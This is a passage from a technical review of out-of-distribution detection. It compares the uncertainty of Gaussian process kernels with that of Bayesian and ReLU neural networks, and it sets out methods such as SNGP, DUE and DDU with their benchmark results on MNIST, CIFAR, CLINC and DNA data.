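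With finite data, the resemblance to a density estimate is fairly weak. A density estimate is proportional to the number of points nearby, while the variance saturates. In the earlier regression example, the variance was close to zero whether there had been one observation or a hundred, so a single outlier in the training set lowers the variance around it almost as much as many points would. The weights are also not always positive, as D'Angelo and Henning state. With noise-free training points at 0 and 1 and a length-scale of 1, the point at 0 has a weight of −0.37 for a new input at 2. It seems safer to treat the variance as a measure of coverage, meaning whether any training point is nearby.

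### Kernels that come from neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Many researchers expect such networks to detect OOD inputs well, because networks with weights drawn from this distribution should disagree about unfamiliar inputs. When such a method fails, however, it is hard to tell whether the model or the approximate posterior caused the failure.

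D'Angelo and Henning avoid this difficulty with a known mathematical result. As the layers of a Bayesian network become infinitely wide, and with a suitable prior on the weights, the network becomes a Gaussian process. For regression, the posterior is then exact. The kernel depends on the network's activation function, which is the function that each unit applies to its input. The most common one is the ReLU, max(0, z), and for one hidden layer its kernel is

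$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

$$k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^{\top}x'}{d}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{k_0(x,x')}{\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}}$$

Here σ_w² and σ_b² are the prior variances of the weights and constant terms (biases), and d is now the number of input dimensions. Setting x′ = x gives the prior variance. With σ_w² = σ_b² = 1 and d = 2, it is 1.5 + |x|²/4, which is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at (2, 2) and 51.5 at (10, 10). So, as with the linear kernel, the prior uncertainty is lowest at the origin, whether or not there are data there.

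D'Angelo and Henning's main test used 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and treated the labels as regression targets. With the RBF kernel, the posterior standard deviation was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the predictions fitted the targets well, but the standard deviation did not follow the data in this way. The same was true of networks with other common activation functions. D'Angelo and Henning also plotted kernel values against the distance between pairs of training points, and for these networks the values did not reflect distance.

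A harder dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings, one with radii between 3 and 4 and the other between 8 and 9. A detector should flag inputs both in the hole in the middle and in the gap between the rings. Only the RBF kernel and networks built from RBF units gave high uncertainty in both places.

Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method for sampling weights from the posterior. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps and kept 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinitely wide network. In one dimension, they also found that the same network fitted the data well under two different priors on the weights, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them.

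These results are for regression. For classification, D'Angelo and Henning sampled finite networks with a logistic output on the two clusters. With ReLU units, the samples agreed closely even in some regions without training points, both in their latent values and in their class probabilities. With cosine or RBF units, uncertainty stayed high away from the clusters. The argument from density estimation does not carry over directly, because exact classification has no formula for the variance. The Gaussian approximations have a variance formula of the same form as in regression, with W⁻¹ in place of the noise, so the argument probably holds about as well for them.

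Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast with two tighter clusters of 200 points each at the same positions. Their Gaussian process classifier, with an RBF kernel, gave high uncertainty everywhere away from the clusters. A Bayesian network gave high uncertainty only near the boundary between the classes, and so did Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the outputs. The dropout result held with up to 10,000 units per layer and with several activation functions.

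### Does good generalisation cost OOD uncertainty?

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior which improves predictions can make OOD detection worse. They fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine curve, with x between 0 and 12.5. One had an RBF kernel, and the other had a periodic kernel, under which function values at inputs a whole period apart are strongly correlated.

| Kernel | Test error (mean squared) | Log marginal likelihood |
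|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.029 ± 0.016 | −27.6 ± 0.5 |
| Periodic | 0.014 ± 0.008 | −23.5 ± 0.4 |

The periodic kernel predicted better, but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range. It also had the better PAC-Bayes bound, which is a theoretical upper limit on the expected error. The bound is tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior, and this favours a prior that allows few functions. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs requires a prior that allows many. (In their extreme case, the prior allows only two functions, and all uncertainty disappears once the data identify the right one.)

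How serious this conflict is depends on what the detector is for. If the curve really is periodic, the confident predictions beyond x = 12.5 are correct, and an alarm there would be useful only to someone who wants to know that the input is new. If the curve stops being periodic at 12.5, the same confidence is dangerous, and nobody could tell from the training data. This is a single one-dimensional problem with a kernel chosen to match it, so it shows that the two aims can conflict, but not that they usually do.

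### ReLU networks at a great distance

The behaviour of ReLU networks far from the data is better understood than their behaviour in the gaps. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider an ordinary network with fixed weights and multiply an input x by an ever larger factor α. Their argument has three steps:

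1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant.
2. As α grows, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. From then on, the difference between the largest class output and the others grows in proportion to α. The softmax, which exponentiates the outputs and divides by their sum, therefore gives one class a probability that approaches 1.

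This holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have the same linear part in a region. A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the outputs by a constant, but this only delays the effect.

Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for networks whose outputs are weighted sums of RBF bumps centred on the training points. With K classes, every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

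$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where γ = 1/(2ℓ²) and A measures how much the weights differ between classes. For example, with ten classes, ℓ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of 3.05. Raising A to 1,000 only increases this distance to 4.30.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, ask what changes when the weights have a Gaussian distribution. For two classes, they approximate the confidence by applying the logistic function to |μ|/√(1 + πσ²/8), where μ and σ² are again the latent mean and variance. Far away, μ grows in proportion to the distance and σ² to its square, so the ratio approaches a constant and the confidence stops short of 1. It is enough to treat only the last layer in this way, which amounts to a Gaussian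 process with a linear kernel on the network's features. In that case the limit is at most

$$\text{logistic}\left(\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the last-layer weights, and λ_min(Σ) is the variance in the direction in which they are most certain.

A limit below 1 may still be high. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later proposed a stronger remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. D'Angelo and Henning use a different infinite-width limit, in which the prior variance grows with the square. The table uses the approximation above to compare the methods for an invented classifier with a latent mean of 2x and a variance of 0, x² or x³.

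| Distance x | Confidence, fixed weights | Confidence, variance x² | Confidence, variance x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

With a variance of x², a detector that uses confidence will probably accept the input at 1,000 as in-distribution, because the classifier is more confident there than at 1. A detector that uses the latent variance will flag it, since the variance there is a million. With the cubic variance, both scores work once x is large enough.

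A larger prior variance for the weights also lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. All of these results describe the limit of infinite distance. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, no two 28 × 28 greyscale images are more than 28 units apart. The theorems also do not cover the empty regions between and around the training data where D'Angelo and Henning found that plausible ReLU networks agree too much.

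### Six classifiers on synthetic data

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested several methods on two-class data with two features and known true class probabilities. Each class had its own distribution of distances r from the centre, and the direction was uniformly random. They trained the methods on between 250 and 10,000 points. One OOD test set had r between 80 and 120, and another between 700 and 1,000.

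Four of the methods used ReLU networks: an ensemble of 20 networks, a variant that biases half the ensemble towards each class, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process classifier with an RBF kernel and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which models the joint density of the inputs and labels. Uncertainty here means the standard deviation of the class probability.

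All six were reasonably well calibrated where there were plenty of data. On the OOD sets they differed sharply:

| Method | Typical OOD probability | Typical OOD uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The four ReLU methods | near 1 | near 0 |
| Gaussian process classifier | about 0.5 | high |
| Dirichlet process mixture | about 0.5, rising towards 1 with more data | high |

On one dataset, though, evidential deep learning gave noisy probabilities of around 0.9, and the ensemble once gave an erratic, non-zero uncertainty. A search over network sizes and training settings mostly confirmed the pattern, since the settings that gave less extreme OOD probabilities tended to produce poor classifiers. Replacing the ReLU with the bounded tanh function lowered the probabilities to around 0.8 and sometimes raised the uncertainty.

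Most of the contrast between the neural networks and the Gaussian process comes from the kernel. The fitted length-scales were between about 5 and 9, so nearly all the OOD points were on the RBF kernel's plateau, where the predicted probability is necessarily 0.5. With a linear kernel, the latent mean would have grown with distance, as it does in the networks. Because of the plateau, the classifier also could not distinguish r = 100 from r = 1,000, although Grefsrud and colleagues argue that scientists may need to recognise both mild and extreme departures.

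The height of the plateau fell as the training set grew. On one dataset, the fitted output variance of the kernel was 1.97 with 250 training points and 1.09 with 10,000, so the uncertainty at r = 1,000 decreased even though none of the new data were near it. A detector that kept the threshold chosen for the smaller training set could then accept inputs it used to reject. In another test, where both classes had the same distribution, the fitted output variance quickly approached zero as data were added, and so did the uncertainty everywhere, including on OOD inputs. This is a weakness of fitting the kernel to labels, because when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, a nearly constant function fits them best and the detector has hardly any signal left.

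In both main datasets, one class has the longer tail, so almost all points far from the centre belong to it. On one of them, the Gaussian process's high uncertainty put its probabilities in the tail too close to 0.5, while the networks' probabilities matched the true frequencies almost perfectly. The networks had extrapolated correctly by luck, which a user could not have known from their outputs. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their three datasets.

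### Networks with better-behaved kernels

A natural reply to D'Angelo and Henning is that the fault lies with the ReLU, and that another activation function could restore the behaviour of the RBF kernel. They make this point themselves. An infinitely wide network with one layer of cosine units has the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(e^{-\sigma_w^2|x-x'|^2/2d} + e^{-\sigma_w^2|x+x'|^2/2d\,-\,2\sigma_b^2}\right)$$

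This is not the cosine kernel, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The last term quickly vanishes as inputs move away from the origin, leaving a constant plus an RBF kernel with length-scale √d/σ_w. On the two clusters, the uncertainty looked just like that of the RBF kernel.

Networks of RBF units are less reliable. Their kernel contains extra factors that shrink as the inputs move away from the origin, so the prior variance shrinks too, and a very distant input can have low epistemic uncertainty. Moving the region where this happens further from the origin requires a wider prior on the centres of the units.

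A stationary kernel depends only on the difference x − x′, so the prior variance is the same everywhere. In *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020) designed activation functions that imitate the Matérn kernels, a stationary family whose smoothest member is the RBF kernel. The resulting networks are only locally stationary, but Meronen and colleagues report better-calibrated OOD uncertainty on benchmarks and on a radar emitter classification task. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) reports that periodic activation functions make the model stationary over the whole input space, so it returns to its prior on OOD inputs. According to the same paper, however, these networks are harder to train, and approximate inference in them is more difficult.

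Another option is to keep the architecture and choose a prior on the weights that imitates a Gaussian process with a good kernel. D'Angelo and Henning object that existing methods do this only within a region that the user specifies in advance. To choose that region, the user would need to know where OOD inputs will appear, which is part of the problem to be solved.

### From two dimensions to images

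All of this evidence for the RBF kernel comes from problems with one or two input variables. A workshop version of the study, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* by Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), acknowledges that the amount of computation required limited it to low-dimensional problems. The longer version adds a test on images.

D'Angelo and Henning divided the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). For each pair, they fitted an exact Gaussian process regression to 1,000 training images and used the posterior standard deviation as the detection score. The OOD images were either the other eight digits or clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over the five pairs. The length-scales for cosine networks come from the formula √d/σ_w and are approximate.

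| Kernel | Length-scale | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine network | 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| RBF | 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine network | 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| RBF | 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network | 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU network | – | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
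| Error-function network | – | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

The RBF kernel has no advantage here. The ReLU kernel, which did badly on the two clusters, detects clothing slightly better than any RBF kernel in the table and does about as well as most of them on unseen digits. Apart from the RBF kernel with a length-scale of 1, the kernels differ on unseen digits by much less than the standard deviation across the five pairs, about 0.06.

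The best length-scale depends on the OOD images. For clothing, the AUROC rises steadily as the length-scale increases from 1 to 28. For other digits, it peaks at a length-scale of around 3 to 5 and then declines slightly. A user who doesn't know which kind of OOD image to expect therefore can't tell which length-scale is best.

Two images that differ by 0.2 in each of the 784 pixels are 5.6 units apart. With a length-scale of 1, their correlation is about 0.0000002, so having one of them in the training set barely reduces the model's uncertainty about the other. With a length-scale of 10, the correlation is 0.85, and the model will also have low uncertainty about many images that don't show digits. D'Angelo and Henning found that no intermediate value avoids both problems for their training set, because some OOD images are closer to the training images in pixel distance than some ID test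 images are.

It is less clear why the ReLU kernel does so well on clothing. Brightness may be the reason, though they did not test this. The kernel's prior variance increases with |x|², and clothes tend to fill more of the frame with bright pixels than thin pen strokes do. If this is the explanation, the detector should do badly on OOD images that are darker than digits, and a high AUROC on clothing would be weak evidence that the kernel recognises familiar images.

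D'Angelo and Henning propose checking whether the inputs with the lowest uncertainty resemble the training data, which does not require an OOD test set. In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the points where the ReLU kernel gave the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits. They also found an ID test image with much higher uncertainty than an image of clothing. The RBF kernel did give low uncertainty to regions around training images, but these regions excluded some digits or included some OOD images, depending on the length-scale.

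Liu and colleagues got their more favourable image result with an RBF kernel that measured distance between learned features instead of pixels. A neural network had learned the 20 features from images of the digits 0 and 1, the same digits used to train the classifiers. They then extrapolated along the straight line through one image of each digit. Their Gaussian process flagged inputs beyond either image, while the Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout did not. Some of these inputs could not occur as ordinary images, because extrapolation can produce pixel values below 0 or above 1. Dropout also gave high uncertainty on most of the unseen digits from 2 to 9. D'Angelo and Henning likewise suggest that a measure of similarity suited to images might overcome the problems they found with pixels.

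## Gaussian process layers trained together with a neural network

Two images can look almost the same and still be far apart in pixel distance. For example, if a 32 × 32 colour image consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black and white, moving the stripes one pixel sideways switches every pixel between black and white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the two images are √3,072, or about 55, units apart. This is the largest distance possible at this size, though a person could hardly tell the images apart.

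*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "contraction" for cases where two images differ less in meaning than in pixels. The opposite, an expansion, often occurs in text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The amount of contraction or expansion varies between inputs, so no single length-scale can correct for it.

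### Learned features and feature collapse

Many detectors therefore apply the kernel to a network's features instead of to pixels:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|h(x)-h(x')|^2\right)$$

Here h(x) is the feature vector from the network's last hidden layer. The network and the Gaussian process usually learn together from the labels, which is called deep kernel learning. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* that more meaningful distances between features also improve accuracy, so training tends to produce them.

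Nothing in joint training makes the network keep information that the labels do not depend on. Suppose two classes in the plane differ only in their first coordinate, a, and the second coordinate, b, stays between −1 and 1 in the training data. A network can classify these data perfectly with the single feature h(a, b) = a. The input (2, 50) is at least 49 units from every training input but has the same feature as (2, 0), so the Gaussian process returns the same low variance for both.

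Feature collapse occurs when the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. A better kernel cannot fix this, because the features no longer contain the difference between the inputs. Liu and colleagues attribute it to minimising the usual training loss, which keeps falling as the network stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes. The features therefore become very sensitive to changes in those directions and insensitive to others.

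Putting a neural network in front of a Gaussian process can make its uncertainty worse at detecting OOD points. This happened in an experiment on two-dimensional data with 500 points per class, in the shape of two ovals or two moons. A Gaussian process on the raw coordinates had high uncertainty everywhere away from the data. With a 12-layer network in front of it, the uncertainty depended strongly on distance from the boundary between the classes, and a separate cluster of OOD points received low uncertainty.

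### Why predictions should be uniform away from the data

The best-known attempt to prevent this is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Jeremiah Liu of Google Research, the lead author of both SNGP papers, is not the Liu of the earlier theorem on Laplace's method. The paper starts with the question of what a classifier should predict for an input about which its training data contain no information.

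Suppose the Brier score measures the quality of a prediction. This is the sum, over all K classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If class k is correct, the score is

$$1 - 2p_k + \sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j^2$$

and lower is better. Off the data, any class could be the correct one, so a cautious classifier minimises its worst possible score. At least one class has a probability of 1/K or less, and the sum of squares is never below 1/K. The worst score is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform prediction achieves this.

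With ten classes, for example, the uniform prediction scores 0.90 whichever class is correct. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores 1.81 if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a broader family of scores that includes the logarithmic score. The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

$$p(k\mid x) = P(\text{ID}\mid x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(k\mid x) + \big(1-P(\text{ID}\mid x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

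If the trained classifier gives a class a probability of 0.95 but the input has a 20 per cent chance of being ID, the mixture gives that class a probability of 0.27.

The argument rests on a worst-case assumption, which is often too pessimistic. For example, Liu and colleagues note that if one of the training classes is "truck" and the new input is a pickup truck, a prediction that favours "truck" is more sensible than a uniform one.

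It also leaves open how to estimate P(ID | x). Liu and colleagues propose distance awareness, meaning that uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average distance between x and the training data. This definition does not quite work, because average distance can be smaller in an empty region than at the training inputs. If the inputs lie on a ring of radius 3.5, the average squared distance to them is 12.25 from the empty centre and 24.5 from a point on the ring. Liu and colleagues give a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as the classic example of distance awareness, but with a length-scale of 1 this model has almost its full prior variance at the centre, as a detector needs. Distance to the nearest training inputs would describe the model's uncertainty better.

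### Spectral normalization and the distance bound

SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary network. It replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, and it limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances. Ideally, the features would satisfy

$$L_1\,|x-x'| \;\le\; |h(x)-h(x')| \;\le\; L_2\,|x-x'|$$

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes to an input from moving its features a long way.

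Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x and outputs x + g(x). Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the correction by at most α times that distance, with α below 1. The correction then cannot cancel the input's movement, and each block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over B blocks these factors multiply, giving L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B.

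The software controls α by limiting the spectral norm of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. At every training step, the software estimates each matrix's norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound c, scales the matrix down until the norm equals c.

With 12 blocks, the guarantee is as follows:

| α | Smallest factor, L₁ | Largest factor, L₂ |
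|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,200 |

This guarantee is very weak unless α is small. With α = 0.5, two inputs 50 units apart could have features only 0.012 apart, which an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 1 treats as practically identical. The theorem also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. Most image networks reduce the number of dimensions, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge makes strict preservation of distance impossible.

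The theorem does not apply to the image experiments of 2020, because Liu and colleagues set c to 6. Smaller values made the classifier less accurate. They suggest that their method controls the norm of convolutional layers only imprecisely and that other parts of the network rescale it. They leave open whether some other mechanism preserves the distances. For BERT, a pretrained language model, they normalized only one layer near the output, reasoning that pretraining already preserves distances well.

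A tight bound would bring back the problems with pixel distance. With α = 0.1, the two striped images would have features at least 15 units apart, so the kernel would treat them as unrelated. Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that a bound on pixel distance still implies a looser bound on differences in meaning, and that a moderate bound balances removing irrelevant detail against losing useful information. This is plausible, but their theorem does not identify the bound that achieves this balance. In practice, they recommend the smallest c that does not reduce accuracy.

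### The Gaussian process layer

An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for 50,000 training images, so SNGP approximates it in five steps:

1. Compute D random features from h(x), usually 1,024 of them:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos\big(W h(x) + b\big)$$

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed after sampling.

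2. Give each class k a weight vector β_k with a Gaussian prior, and use φ(x)ᵀβ_k as its latent value.
3. Train β and the hidden layers together by gradient descent, exactly as in an ordinary network.
4. In the last pass through the training data, add up the covariance matrix that Laplace's method gives:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

where p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for training image i.

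5. For a new input, compute the latent mean φ(x)ᵀβ_k and the variance φ(x)ᵀΣ_kφ(x).

The random features work because of an identity for cosines. For one row w of W and one entry b₁ of b,

$$2\cos(w^{\top}h+b_1)\cos(w^{\top}h'+b_1) = \cos\big(w^{\top}(h-h')\big)+\cos\big(w^{\top}(h+h')+2b_1\big)$$

The last term averages to zero over b₁, and the remaining term averages over w to exp(−|h − h′|²/2), which is the RBF kernel. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is an average over 1,024 random draws, so it is typically off by about 0.03 for distant inputs. Liu and colleagues found that this layer closely followed an exact Gaussian process in a one-dimensional regression, apart from some periodic fluctuations.

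Unlike the exact kernel, the approximation can let the variance shrink everywhere, even far from the data, because each class has only 1,024 weights and a large, varied training set can determine all of them. The factor p(1 − p) works against this shrinkage, since data that the network classifies with great confidence reduce the variance very little, as described earlier for Laplace's method.

Finally, the 2022 version shrinks the latent means before turning them into probabilities:

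$$p(y\mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,V(x)}}\right)$$

where μ(x) holds the latent means of all classes and V(x) is the variance. (In 2020, the softmax was averaged over ten random draws, with similar results.) Take ten classes, one with a latent mean of 5 and the others with 0. The top probability is 0.94 with no variance, 0.88 with a variance of 1 and 0.34 with a variance of 25. With a prior variance of 1, then, the adjustment has little effect, and predictions become nearly uniform only if the latent means themselves return to zero. Liu and colleagues choose the prior variance in 2022 by fitting it to held-out ID data.

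### The score behind the published results

Posterior variance is the obvious detection score for SNGP, but neither paper uses it for its main OOD results. It appears in the 2020 paper as the quantity plotted for the two-dimensional data. On the image and text data, Liu and colleagues use what they call the Dempster–Shafer metric, computed from the latent values of the K classes:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\mu_k(x))}$$

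In 2022 their main image results use the negative of the top class probability instead.

Two inputs can have the same top probability but very different values of u. With ten classes, if one latent value is 5 and the rest are 0, the top probability is 0.94 and u is 0.060. Adding 5 to every latent value leaves the top probability at 0.94 but lowers u to 0.0004. The softmax depends only on differences between the latent values, while u also depends on their size. In a distance-aware model, that size should decrease away from the data.

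This limits what SNGP's results can show about epistemic uncertainty. The top probability mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance affects it only through the adjustment above. The Dempster–Shafer metric has no variance term. Good detection with either score is evidence that the latent means behave well on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that the posterior variance would detect those inputs.

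On the two-dimensional data, the uncertainty depended more on the boundary between the classes when Liu and colleagues plotted a measure based on the class probability instead of the variance. They suggested that variance might be the better score and left the comparison to future work.

### Which component does the work

Both papers test the two changes separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The OOD images are house numbers from the SVHN dataset or photographs from the other CIFAR collection. All the classifiers use the same type of network and are trained on CIFAR images alone. The results predate the common use of large pretrained image networks for detection.

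The 2020 paper reports the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. A higher AUPR is better, but the value for random guessing depends on the proportion of OOD images, so figures for different datasets are not comparable.

| AUPR, 2020 | CIFAR-10 v. SVHN | CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 v. SVHN | CIFAR-100 v. CIFAR-10 |
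|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

SNGP ranks first in every column. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalization and the Gaussian process layer help only when combined, as the theory of feature collapse predicts. SNGP is also much faster than the ensemble, taking 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 38.10 for the ensemble and 3.91 for the plain network.

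The 2022 paper repeats the comparison with the top probability as the score and the AUROC as the measure:

| AUROC, 2022 | CIFAR-10 v. SVHN | CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 v. SVHN | CIFAR-100 v. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
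| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

Nearly all the improvement here comes from the Gaussian process layer. Adding normalization to it lowers the AUROC by 0.004 in the first column and raises it by 0.011 in the third, where the standard deviation between training runs is about 0.02. If feature collapse were the main obstacle on these images, normalization should have helped more, because it is meant to prevent collapse. Either the plain network's features had not collapsed badly, or the loose bound that normalization imposes does little to prevent collapse.

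The advantage over ordinary ensembles also disappears when the OOD images come from the other CIFAR collection, where the ensemble of plain networks beats a single SNGP by 0.012 and 0.016. The papers differ in both the score and the measure, so the tables alone are not enough to explain the change. But the score clearly matters. Liu and colleagues report that the Dempster–Shafer metric reached an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. If that figure is for SNGP, changing the score gained 0.024, compared with only 0.014 from replacing the plain network with SNGP.

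They also tried AugMix, which trains the network on altered copies of each image so that it learns which changes to ignore. AugMix alone raised the plain network's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.923 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, higher than any row of the table, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (0.795 to 0.798). With AugMix and a Gaussian process layer, normalization again did not help on CIFAR-10, though it raised the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.870 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

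The evidence for both components is stronger on data other than images. CLINC is a dataset of chatbot requests that covers 150 known services, with 150 training sentences for each. The network is BERT, and the OOD inputs are 1,500 requests that match none of the services. In another test, the training data are DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, and the OOD inputs are sequences from 60 classes discovered later.

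| AUROC | CLINC requests | Bacterial DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Normalization only | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.969 | 0.672 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.671 |

On both datasets, each component helps alone and the combination works best. On CLINC, however, the 2020 paper describes normalizing only one layer of BERT, so the gain from normalization can hardly come from preserving distances through the whole network. On the DNA sequences, even SNGP ranks a random OOD sequence above a random ID sequence only about two-thirds of the time.

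### Inducing points and fitted densities

Later methods keep the normalized network and change what comes after it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which replaces random features and Laplace's method with variational inference using inducing points.

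The variance formula for inducing points contains the exact prior variance, k(x\*, x\*), so the variance returns to its prior value when an input's features are far from all the inducing points, whatever the size of the training set. SNGP's 1,024 weights do not guarantee this. But the inducing-point method depends more on where its inducing points are. In their one-dimensional regression, Liu and colleagues found that a variational Gaussian process did not return to its prior mean in some places without data. They say that this example does not show their own layer is superior, and that newer variational methods may avoid the problem.

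*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) trains a normalized network as an ordinary classifier, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class instead of using a Gaussian process. An input counts as OOD if its features have a low density under the resulting mixture.

A fitted density keeps falling with distance from the training data, so it can rank very unfamiliar inputs, which an RBF variance cannot do once it reaches its plateau. With only one class, the log density is 50 below its peak at 10 standard deviations from the class mean and 5,000 below at 100, while the RBF variance is on its plateau at both distances. A fitted density is also much less sensitive to a single odd training image. However, if the features of a class form several clusters, a single Gaussian per class fits them poorly and may assign a high density to the empty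 space between them.

Feature collapse affects DUE and DDU as much as SNGP, because all three use only h(x). Liu and colleagues objected in 2022 that such alternatives to SNGP gave encouraging results on small benchmarks but required too much computation for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet. This is their judgement of competing methods, and they report no measurements of the computation required.

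### Calibration under shift

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) find in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that methods of this kind, which compute uncertainty from one pass through a single network, detect OOD inputs well but are poorly calibrated when the data shift. For example, a classifier makes more mistakes as photographs become more blurred, so its uncertainty should rise accordingly, but it can fail to do so even if the method separates house numbers from animals perfectly.

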